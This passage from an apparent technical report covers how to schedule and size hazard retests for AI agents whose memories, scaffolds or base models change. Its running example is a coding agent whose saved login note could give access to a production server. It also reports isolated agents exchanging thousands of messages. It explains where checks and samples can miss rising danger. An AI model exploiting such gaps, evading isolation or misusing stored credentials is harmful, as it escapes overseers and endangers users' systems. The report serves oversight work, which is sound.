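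The size of the allowance is hard to choose because 3-point changes are hard to measure. Zeng and colleagues found run-to-run noise of up to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. By their formula, detecting a 3-point change at that noise level takes about 35 full runs of each version. Wei and colleagues give a stricter formula for checking a series of updates on fresh tasks. For seven updates, a 3-point margin of error and a 5% overall chance of a mistake, it requires almost 11,000 tasks per update. A developer will rarely be able to prove that a change stayed within 3 points, so it seems wise to apply a minimum allowance even when the measured gain is zero.

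*Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) shows how much an agent can change through edits that each pass a narrow check. The experiment updated a customer-service agent's standing instructions over ten rounds while keeping its model, tools and scaffold code fixed. It stored the instructions as a network of linked rules, and a program checked each edit for contradictions and duplicates only among nearby rules. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 9% to 66%, compared with 19% for a version that kept its instructions as ordinary text.

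This is good evidence that narrow checks can keep instructions consistent, at least for one model in one kind of work. But the gain was 57 points over ten updates, or almost 6 per update. If a hazard score had risen at the same rate, the agent would have crossed a 20-point margin at the fourth update.

The allowance count doesn't include changes in performance that happen outside the recorded releases, so a whole-system retest should also be due on a fixed date, even if the margin isn't used up.

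### When full retests crowd out deeper ones

Someone could object that this schedule would waste the testers' time. If the coding agent receives one 3-point change a week, a full retest would be due every seven weeks, or about seven times a year, at a total cost of $420,000. The same experts would otherwise be looking for dangers that the standard tests don't cover, so a team that spends the whole year repeating old tests may miss a new kind of attack. According to Wei and colleagues, how to divide a testing budget among different kinds of checks is an open problem.

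The cost form supports part of this objection. Suppose p is 5% at each retest and L is still $2 million. If nobody updates the tests and d falls from 0.8 to 0.5, each retest prevents an expected loss of $50,000, and seven prevent $350,000. If the developer instead spends the $60,000 for one retest on a deeper study that keeps d at 0.8, the other six prevent $480,000 for the same total cost, because the study improves every later retest.

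But the developer shouldn't free up money by skipping a retest that is due. They can delay a release, or combine several edits into one and measure their joint gain, which may be smaller than the total from allowing 3 points for each edit. They can also add safeguards early, which may allow a higher action line and a wider margin. Setting aside the budget for deeper studies at the start of the year keeps routine retests from using it up. If the agent changes so fast that the remaining money can't cover the retests, the changes should slow down.

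### Decision table

The table applies when the base model is unchanged, the allowances haven't used up the margin, and no scheduled retest is due. Otherwise, the developer should run a whole-system retest. "The sum" is the last hazard score plus the largest plausible gain.

| Attribution | The sum stays below the action line | The sum reaches the action line |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: one part accounts for nearly all the gain, and the range for the interaction is narrow and close to zero | Component retest of that part in the current configuration | Whole-system retest |
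| Uncertain: the ranges are wide, as in *AgenticSTS* | Component retest of every part that could plausibly matter, and a sample of the other hazard tests | More monitoring runs if they could bring the sum below the line, otherwise a whole-system retest |
| Interacting: two parts add more together than separately | Component retest with both new parts in place, including tasks that need both, and a sample of the other hazard tests | Whole-system retest |

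## Run the retest after a memory, scaffold or base-model change

A memory or prompt has an effect only when a model reads it and acts through tools, so testers can't examine a changed memory or prompt by itself. In a component retest, they run the whole agent on selected hazard tests and vary only the part that changed.

As with the game-playing agent's guides, the effect of a text depends on the model that reads it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models advice that a strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, wrote from what it learned in simulated trading. On the benchmark's scale, advice from the best method raised the score by 1.96 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.27 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.03 for Qwen3.5-9B.

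### Memory: freeze a copy and test the copy

The agent keeps writing notes during testing, so testers need to copy its memory and test the copy. Lin and colleagues did this at six points in an agent's life. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, simulates a market using price patterns from a cryptocurrency exchange. In each episode the agent makes three trading decisions over 24 market steps. Its score is the return on its starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking trading limits or letting its wealth fall too far below its peak.

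The agent goes through five learning episodes and may update its memory after each. Depending on the method, the memory holds rules, summaries of past episodes, or a document of advice that the agent rewrites. The model and tools never change. Lin and colleagues copied the memory before the first episode and after each of the five, then tested the agent with each copy on held-out episodes, without updating the memory. They compared the results with those of an agent that went through the same episodes without learning, and with those of the learning agent tested without access to its memory.

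For the coding agent, the testers would copy all 46 notes and their index, and start each hazard task from a fresh copy so that nothing the model writes in one task carries over to the next. They would also run the same tasks with the 6 notes from the assessment. If a task spans several sessions, the agent can write to its copy until the task ends, and the testers then delete that copy.

The held-out tasks need to include places where the notes apply. The login note will do nothing on a standard practice network, because the server it describes isn't there. Testers have to add a replica of the server at the address in the note and see whether the agent uses the login to reach it. They also need unfamiliar networks, because notes can help in one setting and not in another. In the trading study, the SkillBoost method beat the agent that never learned by 1.60 on episodes similar to those it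 had learned from, but by only 0.54 when Lin and colleagues changed the opponents or the way the market data looked. The SkillOpt method beat the agent that never learned by 0.76 on the similar episodes but did worse than it by 0.27 on the changed ones.

A frozen memory doesn't give a fixed score, because the model still varies from run to run. Lin and colleagues ran one frozen SkillBoost memory 50 times on a single similar episode. It beat the non-learning agent in 43 runs, with an average gain of 0.82, but in the worst few runs it lost by more than 1.2. On one changed episode, it did worse in 48 of 50 runs.

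Testers also cannot rebuild a user's memory in the laboratory by giving a new agent the same work. Lin and colleagues presented the same five learning episodes in three different orders and measured each method's gain at the end.

| Order of the learning episodes | SkillOpt | SkillBoost | Consolidated Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +5.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Reversed | −3.9 | +5.9 | +2.4 |
| Shuffled | +0.9 | +0.6 | +2.4 |

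SkillOpt did best in the original order, SkillBoost in the reversed order and Consolidated Memory in the shuffled order. The test had only ten chances to update the memory in each order, so the size of these swings is uncertain. But a developer who wants to know what a particular set of notes does has to test that set.

One snapshot may also be unrepresentative of the weeks around it. In some of the trading runs, the market's behavior reversed after the third episode. Measured on the reversed market, SkillBoost was 0.28 behind the agent that never learned when the reversal happened, 0.38 ahead one episode later, and level after two. Once Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the methods' improvements after the reversal was statistically significant, so some of this movement may be noise. A developer with a single snapshot couldn't tell whether it was. Keeping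 a weekly copy of the notes takes almost no resources, and if the hazard score has risen, testers can run the older copies to find out when.

Some agents test a proposed update before saving it, but that check is a poor substitute for a retest. Lin and colleagues found that such checks agreed with results on unseen episodes only 56% to 57% of the time. A stricter rule for accepting updates cut the share of harmful ones from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mainly by accepting fewer updates of any kind. The checks also test for losses in performance, so the login note would pass because it makes the agent better at its job.

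Five rounds of simulated trading differ greatly from months of programming, and none of the episodes tests anything dangerous, so the procedure transfers to hazard tests better than the numerical results do.

### Scaffold: repeat the old tests and write new ones

After a scaffold change, testers repeat the hazard tests behind every finding that the change put in doubt, which for the file-search tool was four of the six. Someone also has to work out what the new tool makes possible and write tasks for it, because the old suite was written before the tool existed. For file search, one task might hide a password in a shared drive with 50,000 files, which the old agent could never have read through. The program that watches for stolen data also needs new recordings of the agent using the search tool to find the customer records.

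Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) combined old and new tests in this way in *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, though for ordinary work. They kept the base model fixed and expanded its scaffold in three to six stages by adding tools, skills or specialist agents (helpers that each control the tools for one kind of record or software). The 802 tasks come from two existing benchmarks. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers office workflows, and Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of professional software. The tasks use 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents in total.

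The most widely needed items are added first, and none are removed. Each task joins at the first stage where everything it needs is available, so it always needs at least one new item. At every stage, the agent attempts the new tasks and all the earlier ones. In the basic experiment, it starts each stage with no memory, so only the added items or random variation can explain a loss on an old task.

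Ke and colleagues report two sets of losses, and they differ a good deal.

| What the scaffold gained | "Performance drop" in the opening diagram | Largest forgetting in the summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 12.1% | 5.3% |
| Skills | 13.8% | 4.0% |
| Specialist agents | 46.4% | 34.7% |

The diagram's caption attributes its drops to the growth of the scaffold alone but gives no formula for them. The table uses backward transfer, which compares an agent's results on earlier tasks under the final scaffold with its results when those tasks first appeared. The 34.7% is the backward transfer of one agent, Codex, on Agents' Last Exam. It must be a share of the original score, since Codex passed only about 4% of those tasks, and it probably amounts to a few lost tasks at most. A developer can't use either column to work out how much their own agent would lose.

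A larger scaffold can also raise the average while old tasks fail. A simple agent running GPT-5 passed 26.0% of the office tasks when it had only the tools each task needed. With the full set of tools it passed 30.2%, but it used almost three times as many tokens and its backward transfer was still negative. When a lead agent working with specialist agents failed a task it had once solved, it had often stopped calling a specialist that the task needed.

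A lower score on a hazard retest after an upgrade may only mean that the agent has too many tools to choose from, and an attacker could switch most of them off. To guard against this, testers can borrow the comparison from Ke and colleagues, running the intrusion tasks once with every tool and once with only the relevant ones, and use the higher score.

A new skill can also look harmless simply because the model never opened it. In the same benchmark, agents based on GPT-5 used almost none of the skills on offer, while Codex with GPT-5.5 used 82% of them and Claude Code used 15%. If a component retest of a new skill shows no rise in the hazard score, the testers should check the traces to see whether the model opened the skill.

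Old memories can also make a new scaffold look weaker than it is. Ke and colleagues warn that notes from an earlier scaffold can become stale and steer the agent towards methods that no longer suit it. Their experiments don't measure this directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed. An agent that wrote short reflections on its past tool use passed 38.6% of the office tasks, compared with 30.2% for one with no memory. On Agents' Last Exam, most methods of storing experience did no better than no memory, and saving complete records of past work lowered the pass rate from 12.2% to 7.9%.

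In one control, the agent had all the final tools from the start, so it never learned under a smaller scaffold. If outdated notes had been lowering its pass rate, this should have raised it, but the rate was 37.9% instead of 38.6%. With specialist agents, the same control raised the pass rate from 18.5% to 20.3%, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and the method in that test learned by rewriting its own code, not by keeping notes.

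The risk is still plausible enough to plan for. Suppose several of the coding agent's notes contain instructions to explore a project by listing one folder at a time. The model may follow them and ignore the new search tool, so the intrusion score would hardly move on release day. A month later, after the model has replaced those notes, the score could be much higher. It seems sensible to run the intrusion tasks both with the current notes and without the outdated ones, and to repeat the test after a few weeks of use.

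Ke and colleagues only add to the scaffold. In real releases, developers also edit and delete parts of it, and deleting a confirmation prompt could raise a hazard score without adding any ability.

### Base model: repeat everything and tune the scaffold again

A new base model calls for a retest of the whole system, and the hard part is choosing which scaffold to use. Testing with the old scaffold shows what users get if they upgrade automatically, but it can understate what the new model could do with better instructions.

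Ke and colleagues' benchmark shows that testing with a fixed scaffold can hide much of a skill's effect. GPT-5 ignored skills that GPT-5.5 used heavily, so a skill that made no difference to the old model could matter to its successor. Better instructions can also change how much a model uses its skills. When Ke and colleagues applied GEPA, which automatically rewrites an agent's instructions based on feedback from its tasks, GPT-5's pass rate on the office tasks rose from 18.9% to 24.1%. With a version of GEPA that saw only the relevant skills while learning, the share of skills GPT-5 used rose from almost none to 31%.

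Tuning can also make an agent worse at new tasks. In the tool experiments on Agents' Last Exam, GEPA improved results on earlier tasks but left performance on newly introduced tasks 28.5% lower than before that stage's tuning. Ke and colleagues suggest that it may have fitted the instructions too closely to its practice tasks. A team that tuned the coding agent's scaffold on bug repairs might therefore accidentally make the agent worse at intrusion and report a reassuringly low intrusion score.

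In a careful retest, the testers would tune the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and skills on practice intrusion tasks kept separate from the hazard tests, then run the full hazard tests on the tuned agent. They would also run a sample of the tests on the new model in the old scaffold. For each hazard, they would compare the higher of the two scores with the action line.

Memory needs separate attention, because the new model will start to rewrite notes that the old one left. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained a long-running agent's memory partway through a series of sessions. They compared the result with a paired run that kept the original model, since agents lose stored facts over time anyway. Replacing the model made the memory lose additional facts that it had kept until then. Memories that the agent searches or manages through tools were almost unaffected.

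The developer should therefore copy the notes before the switch and test the new model on that copy, which contains everything the old model had saved. A second test, after the new model has worked for a while, shows which notes it has kept. The hazard score could fall if the new model drops the login for the trial server, or rise if it drops the user's instruction never to touch the production server.

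### Stopping a test early

Retesting is expensive, and some of the cost comes from running more tests than the decision needs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario. At $5 to $15 a run for a complex agent, checking 50 scenarios after a change would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 100-run estimate suits an agent that normally passes about 90% of the time. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a rise in the coding agent's intrusion score from 38% to 48% takes about 207 runs.

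AgentAssay adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail, for when there are too few runs to tell a real change from luck. Bhardwaj designed the verdicts to detect an agent that has got worse, so a hazard test, where a high score is the concern, has to reverse them. With an action line of 50%, the agent is below the line if the whole confidence interval for its score is below 50%, has reached the line if the whole interval is above, and is otherwise undecided. A score of 38 out of 100 gives a 95% interval of 29% to 48%, which is below the line. A score of 42 out of 100 gives 33% to 52%, which is undecided, although it would count as below the line under a simple pass-or-fail rule. The testers would then run more tasks, and if they can't, they should treat the agent as having reached the line.

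Bhardwaj also uses the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test to decide when to stop testing. Suppose the testers want to know whether the intrusion score is still 38% or has reached 50%, and they accept a 5% chance of missing a rise and a 10% chance of a false alarm. They keep a running ratio that starts at 1, and multiply it by 1.32 (50% / 38%) after each success and by 0.81 (50% / 62%) after each failure. If the ratio rises to 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10), they stop and conclude that the agent has reached 50%. If it falls to 0.056 (0.05 / 0.90), they stop and conclude that it has not.

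Nine successes or 14 failures in a row would end the test. Mixed results take longer, but on average the test would end after about 82 tasks if the score is still 38% and about 67 if it has reached 50%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 145. The tasks must be in random order, since a run of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, which cover five models and three kinds of work, sequential stopping reduced the number of runs by 78%. A separate method, which sets the number of runs after measuring how much the agent's behavior varies, cut the total by a factor of four to seven for stable agents. Both results come from a technical report by one researcher. Its 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so they were probably much shorter than an attempted intrusion.

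AgentAssay also found that comparing detailed features of the traces, such as which tools the agent used, detected 86% of changes where pass rates alone detected none. This is a good way to notice that an agent behaves differently, but it doesn't show whether the agent has become more dangerous. The report also claims savings of 100% for checks that only reanalyse traces from earlier runs, but those checks can't cover a note or tool added since those runs.

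### Choosing a subset of the tasks

Testers can also save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the tasks using an agent's traces. They group the tasks by whether the agent solved them in a recent full run. They remove words that give away the result, such as "tests passed", and convert each trace into a list of numbers so that similar traces end up close together. They then pick the tasks whose traces are nearest the center of each group.

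Ayyad and colleagues tested the method on 58 runs of software agents. In 45, the same agent repeated its tasks with nothing changed. In 6, the model or settings differed, and the other 7 came from five different agent frameworks, which is similar to replacing the scaffold. With 10% of the tasks, the median gap between the subset's score and the full score was under 5 percentage points. On the runs where they measured token use, running only the subset cut it from 3.44 billion tokens to 345 million. The method's average error was only 3% to 11% smaller than that of the best random method, but its worst errors were much smaller than those of an unlucky random draw.

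Most of those runs are repeats of an unchanged agent, so the overall figures are least informative about the case a developer cares about most, a new scaffold or model. The error is also too large for a close decision. The coding agent's intrusion score could now be within 2 points of the threshold, and a subset that is often several points off can't show whether the agent is above or below it.

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) choose tasks without needing any earlier runs, which would help with a new base model. They compared 14 strategies on ten benchmarks, with between 12 and 101 agents on each. The most accurate strategy for estimating an agent's average score sorted the tasks into categories, by attributes such as project, type and length, and took one from each category in turn. With 20% of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the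 ten benchmarks. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 tasks instead of 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimate was off by 0.8 points.

A different strategy was best at finding failures. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate how hard each task looked and ran the hardest first. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent failed 53.0% of the tasks selected this way, compared with 27.4% of randomly selected tasks.

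Hazard testers therefore have to decide what they are looking for before they choose a strategy. In a capability test, such as an intrusion test, the worrying result is a success, so the difficulty ratings would mislead them. A subset of the hardest tasks would mostly contain tasks that the agent can't do, which would make the agent look safer than it is. Testers who want early warning should prefer tasks slightly beyond what the agent could do at its assessment, along with tasks that the new part might make easier. In a test of bad behavior, such as exposing passwords, testers are looking for failures, and the language model could rate how strongly each task pushes the agent toward that behavior.

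### Why average success says little about rare behavior

Any method that picks subsets to match an average is likely to miss unusual events. Ayyad and colleagues choose the most typical tasks in each group, which are good for predicting the overall score, but the task that leads the agent to an old login is probably not typical. Asgari and colleagues' ten benchmarks measure ordinary work, such as repairing software and browsing the web, so the results don't show how well any strategy finds dangerous behavior.

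In the trading study, Lin and colleagues measured how often an agent got worse at one kind of market after learning about others. With SkillOpt this happened in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than the 23.6% for the agent that never learned anything. But when the SkillOpt agent did get worse, it lost 5.6 on average, compared with 3.1 for the other agent. In the worst tenth of all cases it lost 12.7, compared with 7.5. Because an average can hide results like these, hazard testers could also report the highest-scoring tenth of their tasks or snapshots alongside the average.

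Detecting rare events also takes more runs than most retests contain. Suppose the coding agent exposed a password in 1% of maintenance jobs at its assessment, and its new notes have raised that to 3%. A subset of 20 jobs would show no exposure 54% of the time. If the leak depends on one task that makes the agent open a particular note, repeating the other tasks won't reveal it, and a random fifth of the suite will leave that task out 80% of the time.

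The testers should therefore use a subset of tasks only to estimate scores that are far from the action line. They should run every task that involves the changed part, every task written for a rare behavior, and every task the agent has never solved. Even then, it takes 299 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the agent exposes a password in fewer than 1% of jobs. If a thousand programmers each give it one such job a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten exposed passwords a day.

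## Decide which other instances to retest

A retest gives a hazard score for one instance. If that score has risen, other copies of the agent may have the same problem, and the developer has to work out which ones. Attributing the rise to a component helps because each component reaches other instances by a different route.

| What the instances share | Who may have the change | Who to retest |
|---|---|---|
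| Base model | Every product that runs the same model release, whatever its scaffold | One instance for each scaffold, with a whole-system retest |
| Scaffold | Every instance that has installed the release | One instance for each base model in use, and a few with large memories |
| Memory or skill library that several instances read | Every instance that can read it, and any that saved something from it earlier | At least one reader for each combination of base model and permissions |
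| Copied memory | Instances whose copy dates from after the change | Each copy as it is now, because the notes may have changed since |
| Private memory | Nobody knows in advance | A random sample |

In the first two rows, a few tests can cover thousands of instances. Suppose the file-search tool raised the coding agent's intrusion score, and users can choose among three base models. The developer has to test the new release with each model, but not on every machine. Users who haven't installed the release don't have the tool, so the developer can use installation records to exclude them.

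### A workaround in a shared library

Some systems let many instances read and write one store. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe Spark, their company's memory service. An agent can save a short rule after a task, and every agent connected to the store can then find it, regardless of user or model. Spark also combines related rules into new ones that no agent wrote, so part of a dangerous rule could survive in a combined one after someone deletes the original.

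Wei and colleagues discuss a problem that can arise when companies share skills like this. One team's agent saves a workaround that suits its own permissions and data, and the library offers it to teams whose permissions and data are different. For example, a skill that has the coding agent restart the trial server with an administrator login might be harmless in the team that wrote it, but in another team the same kind of login might also give access to the production server.

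A faulty shared skill can cause the same error in every instance that reads it, and Wei and colleagues warn that such correlated errors may escape detection. A developer who compared two instances that read the same skill library would get matching results and might conclude that nothing was wrong. It's better to compare one of them with an instance that has an earlier version of the library, or none.

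Wei and colleagues recommend that a company repair the damage by identifying every user of the skill, withdrawing the affected versions, restoring the workflows that depended on them, and investigating any unauthorized actions. Records of which version each deployment loaded make it much easier to identify the users. Undoing the edit isn't enough, because agents may have saved their own skills, notes or cached files based on it. The retest list should therefore include instances that once read the skill, even if they have since lost access. Wei and colleagues rely on published cases and reasoning, and don't measure how often or how fast a bad skill spreads.

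### One skill, different base models

Testing one instance that uses a shared library doesn't show how the library affects instances running other models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, gave seven models the same human-written skills on 607 tasks. On 103 of the tasks, the skills raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered the score of Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, by 8.8 points. In 86% of the weaker models' failed runs on those tasks, the model broke a requirement already written in the skill.

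Yang and colleagues picked the 103 tasks because the skills helped stronger models much more than weak ones, so the selection produces part of the gap between them. Over all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by strength. The selected tasks are still the relevant ones for a developer, who needs to find the one skill in the library that is dangerous on some model. An average over the whole library would hide that skill.

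Rewording a skill can also change which models benefit from it. Kimi-K3, a strong model, rewrote the skills to make them easier to follow, without seeing any record of the weaker models' attempts. Gemma-4-E4B's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.029 to 0.170. A developer who doesn't retest after an edit to a shared skill because it seems to be only a clarification could miss a gain on instances that run small models.

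*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between writing useful improvements and benefiting from them, two abilities that a shared library brings together. In the experiments, one model does the tasks, and another reads the logs and revises the agent's skills (on one benchmark, its prompts and memories too).

They first kept the models doing the tasks fixed and tried seven different models as the skill writer. The best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the most useful skills, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. So the fact that a small, cheap model wrote an addition to the library isn't a good reason for the developer to ignore it.

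They then kept the same three writers and changed the model doing the tasks. The table shows each model's starting score and its gain, in percentage points, with whichever of the three writers helped it most. MCP-Atlas tasks use outside tools, and SkillsBench tasks are jobs in many fields for which stored procedures are useful.

| Model doing the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
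|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6%) | +1.0 (from 3.6%) | +5.8 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7%) | +4.3 (from 25.0%) | +1.1 (from 4.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2%) | +7.0 (from 28.0%) | +7.0 (from 0.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0%) | +3.6 (from 42.4%) | +15.1 (from 5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2%) | +3.2 (from 54.0%) | +3.5 (from 24.4%) |
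| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2%) | +3.6 (from 61.0%) | +5.8 (from 25.6%) |

Mid-strength models gained the most on software and tool tasks. Qwen3-32B, one of the weakest models, opened a skill in 25% of its SkillsBench runs, while Opus 4.6 did so in 96%. According to a language model that judged the logs, Qwen3-32B followed the guidance 14% of the time when it did open a skill, compared with 76% for Opus. A dangerous skill might therefore have no effect on an instance running a weak model until the user upgrades the model.

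Lin, Wu and colleagues think the strongest models gained little because they had little room to improve. That fits the software tasks, but not SkillsBench, where Opus 4.6 started at 25.6% and gained only 5.8 points. Each model in the table also used improvements drawn from its own runs, whereas the models in the experiment by Yang and colleagues all read the same library. Reporting the best of three writers probably makes all the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

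In other results, by contrast, the weaker model gained more. Tablan and colleagues had two models handle requests from simulated bank customers and save rules afterwards, then gave each model a frozen copy of the other's store of rules. The success rate rose by 22.4 points for Mistral Large, the weaker model, and by 6.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5. The agents had written these rules after seeing verified solutions to the same tasks, so sharing them was closer to passing on answers than to teaching a general skill. That is still a reason to retest, because if one instance works out how to get into a server, every instance that reads its store may be able to do the same.

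Since the studies disagree about which models gain most, the developer can't test only the strongest model and assume that the others gained less. But the action line applies to the score itself, and a strong model with a small gain can still have the highest score. Suppose the line is 50%, and the last intrusion scores were 38% on one base model and 20% on a smaller one. If a new shared skill adds 5 points to the first and 32 to the second, the first rises to 43% and the second to 52%, which is over the line. The developer should apply the margin rule to each base model separately, using that model's last score and measured gain.

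The same is true of a scaffold release. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared pairings of model and scaffold on three sets of terminal and professional tasks. The best scaffold for each of Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek varied between sets, while Kimi did best with the same scaffold on all three.

### The same notes beside a different memory system

"Shared memory" can mean that two instances hold the same notes, or that they use the same code to store and retrieve notes. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* separates the two with a 2×2 design. It varies the mechanism (how an agent stores and retrieves experience) independently of the content (the experience itself) as agents move from programming problems to maths problems. The paper tests seven transplant conditions and five memory systems, ranging from simple text search to layered designs evolved by automated methods.

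The effect of moving the mechanism depended on the system and had no consistent direction. Moving the content helped only a little compared with having no memory, at least when the agent could search the old notes but not add to them. The largest gain from a transplant was 15 points for the weaker model and 7 for the stronger. Both models are small by current standards (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion), so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would respond.

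In the sharing table, the method for retrieving notes counts as scaffold and the notes count as memory. If a release changes how the coding agent picks notes, testers should try it with several different memories, because its effect depends on which notes are available. If a team copies its notes to an instance with a different retrieval method, testers should test the notes with that method, because a good result on the original instance doesn't show that they will work there.

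Programming and maths are very different, and notes may carry over better between more similar jobs. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents notes from other kinds of coding work. General lessons raised GPT-5-mini's average score on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as writing a quick test before submitting, and only 5.5% came from specific algorithms. Complete logs of past work instead lowered the score on Terminal-Bench from 31.5% to 27.0%, and the agent sometimes copied commands that didn't suit the new task.

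These averages suggest that it is more urgent to retest a team that does similar work than one that does unrelated work. They don't apply to the login note, which could help an intruder in any project whose agent can reach the server.

A copied memory may also be used with a new base model. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models each turn 48 invented histories into memories, then tested each model on its own memories and on the other's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. With free-text notes, swapping memories changed accuracy by 9.9 points for one model and by 13.3 points in the opposite direction for the other. Accuracy barely changed when the memories were records with fixed fields, such as project, deadline and date.

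The coding agent keeps free-text notes, so the developer should treat a copy that runs on a different model as a new configuration. Results from two small models can't show how large the change would be on the models people use now.

### Three changes to one scaffold

Anthropic's account of the drop in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 shows that a shared part can narrow a search but still leave a lot of work. The three changes it describes affected different models for different periods.

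| Change | Shipped | Undone or fixed | Models affected | Why testing didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn, not once | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
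| Limit on message length added to the instructions | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of tests used too narrow a set of evaluations |

The changes affected three products that share a scaffold: Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). They did not affect the API, through which other companies' software calls the models directly. Anthropic could confirm immediately that the API and the systems that run the models were working normally, which suggested that the faults were in the scaffold rather than the base model. Users of the Agent SDK and Cowork therefore had to check their agents for these faults, even though most of the attention was on Claude Code. Companies that used the API with their own scaffolds did not have to.

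Dates, models and settings narrow the list further. An instance on Sonnet 4.6 with default settings could have had the first two faults on April 2, but would have had none of the three on April 12 if its user had installed the updates. Users who had chosen high reasoning effort by hand were never exposed to the first change, and the bug could only affect sessions that had been idle for an hour. The change record for each instance holds most of these facts, but the developer would have to check the logs to find out whether a session had been idle.

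Even after Anthropic knew the scaffold was at fault, it had to find out which change was responsible. The complaints had at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating them in early March and resolved the last problem on April 20.

Anthropic's own instances also differed from its customers'. Some staff used a version meant for testing new features, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version. A developer who retests only its own copy of an agent could miss a danger for the same reasons, so it should also retest at least one normal customer installation.

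Anthropic also reports that the length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so an instance that received only the limit might not have gotten worse. An instance with the same part is therefore worth retesting, but it may not have the same problem.

Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for changes that could make the model less capable. Gradual rollouts would also help with hazard tests, because the developer could give a new scaffold to a tenth of instances, compare them with the others, and run the hazard tests before the rest receive it.

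### Thousands of private memories

When instances keep private memories, the developer has no shared file to trace. The developer should still check that the memories are separate, because METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

If they are, and there are too many to test, the developer can test a random sample, using a frozen copy of each memory. If a fraction p of all instances has a problem, the chance that none of n randomly chosen instances has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of instances needed for 95% confidence of including at least one case:

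n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The sample size n is 59 for a problem in 5% of instances and 299 for a problem in 1%. These numbers are nearly the same for ten thousand instances as for ten million. If there are only a thousand instances, samples of 57 and about 258 are enough.

If all 59 instances pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of instances have the problem. In a deployment of a thousand, that could still be 49 instances. To have a 95% chance of including one particular instance, the testers would have to test 950. Random sampling is a good way to find problems that many memories share, such as notes that encourage the model to skip a confirmation step, but a poor way to find one team's login note.

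These sample sizes also assume that the test always detects the problem in an instance that has it. If the test detects it with probability d, testing a random instance reveals the problem with probability p × d, which replaces p in the formula.

| Chance that the test detects the problem | Sample for a problem in 5% of instances | Sample for a problem in 1% of instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
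| 80% | 74 | 373 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 |
| 10% | 598 | 2,995 |

Detection is likely to be worse for private memories than for memories that testers know well, because testers can't build a replica of the server that a login note refers to if they haven't read the note.

If one run has a 50% chance of detecting the problem, three runs on each instance raise the chance to 87.5%, provided the runs are independent. That cuts the sample from 119 instances to 67 but increases the number of runs from 119 to 201, so repeating the test is worthwhile only if setting up an instance takes more effort than running the test. Repetition won't help if the test misses the problem because a server is absent.

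A first step that takes less work is to have a language model read every memory and flag notes that mention logins, servers, permissions or ways around a check. The testers could then build suitable tests for the flagged instances and randomly sample the rest. They could also sample instances with old, full memories separately from those with new ones, since Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations became more common as memories grew. A sample of 59 from each group supports the 5% statement for each group, while 59 in total supports it only for the whole deployment.

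If one instance in the sample of 59 has the problem, the best estimate for all instances is 1.7%, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 9%, so up to about 90 instances in a deployment of a thousand might have it. The testers should find the note responsible, search the other instances' memories for notes with the same purpose, even if the wording is different, and test the instances that have them.

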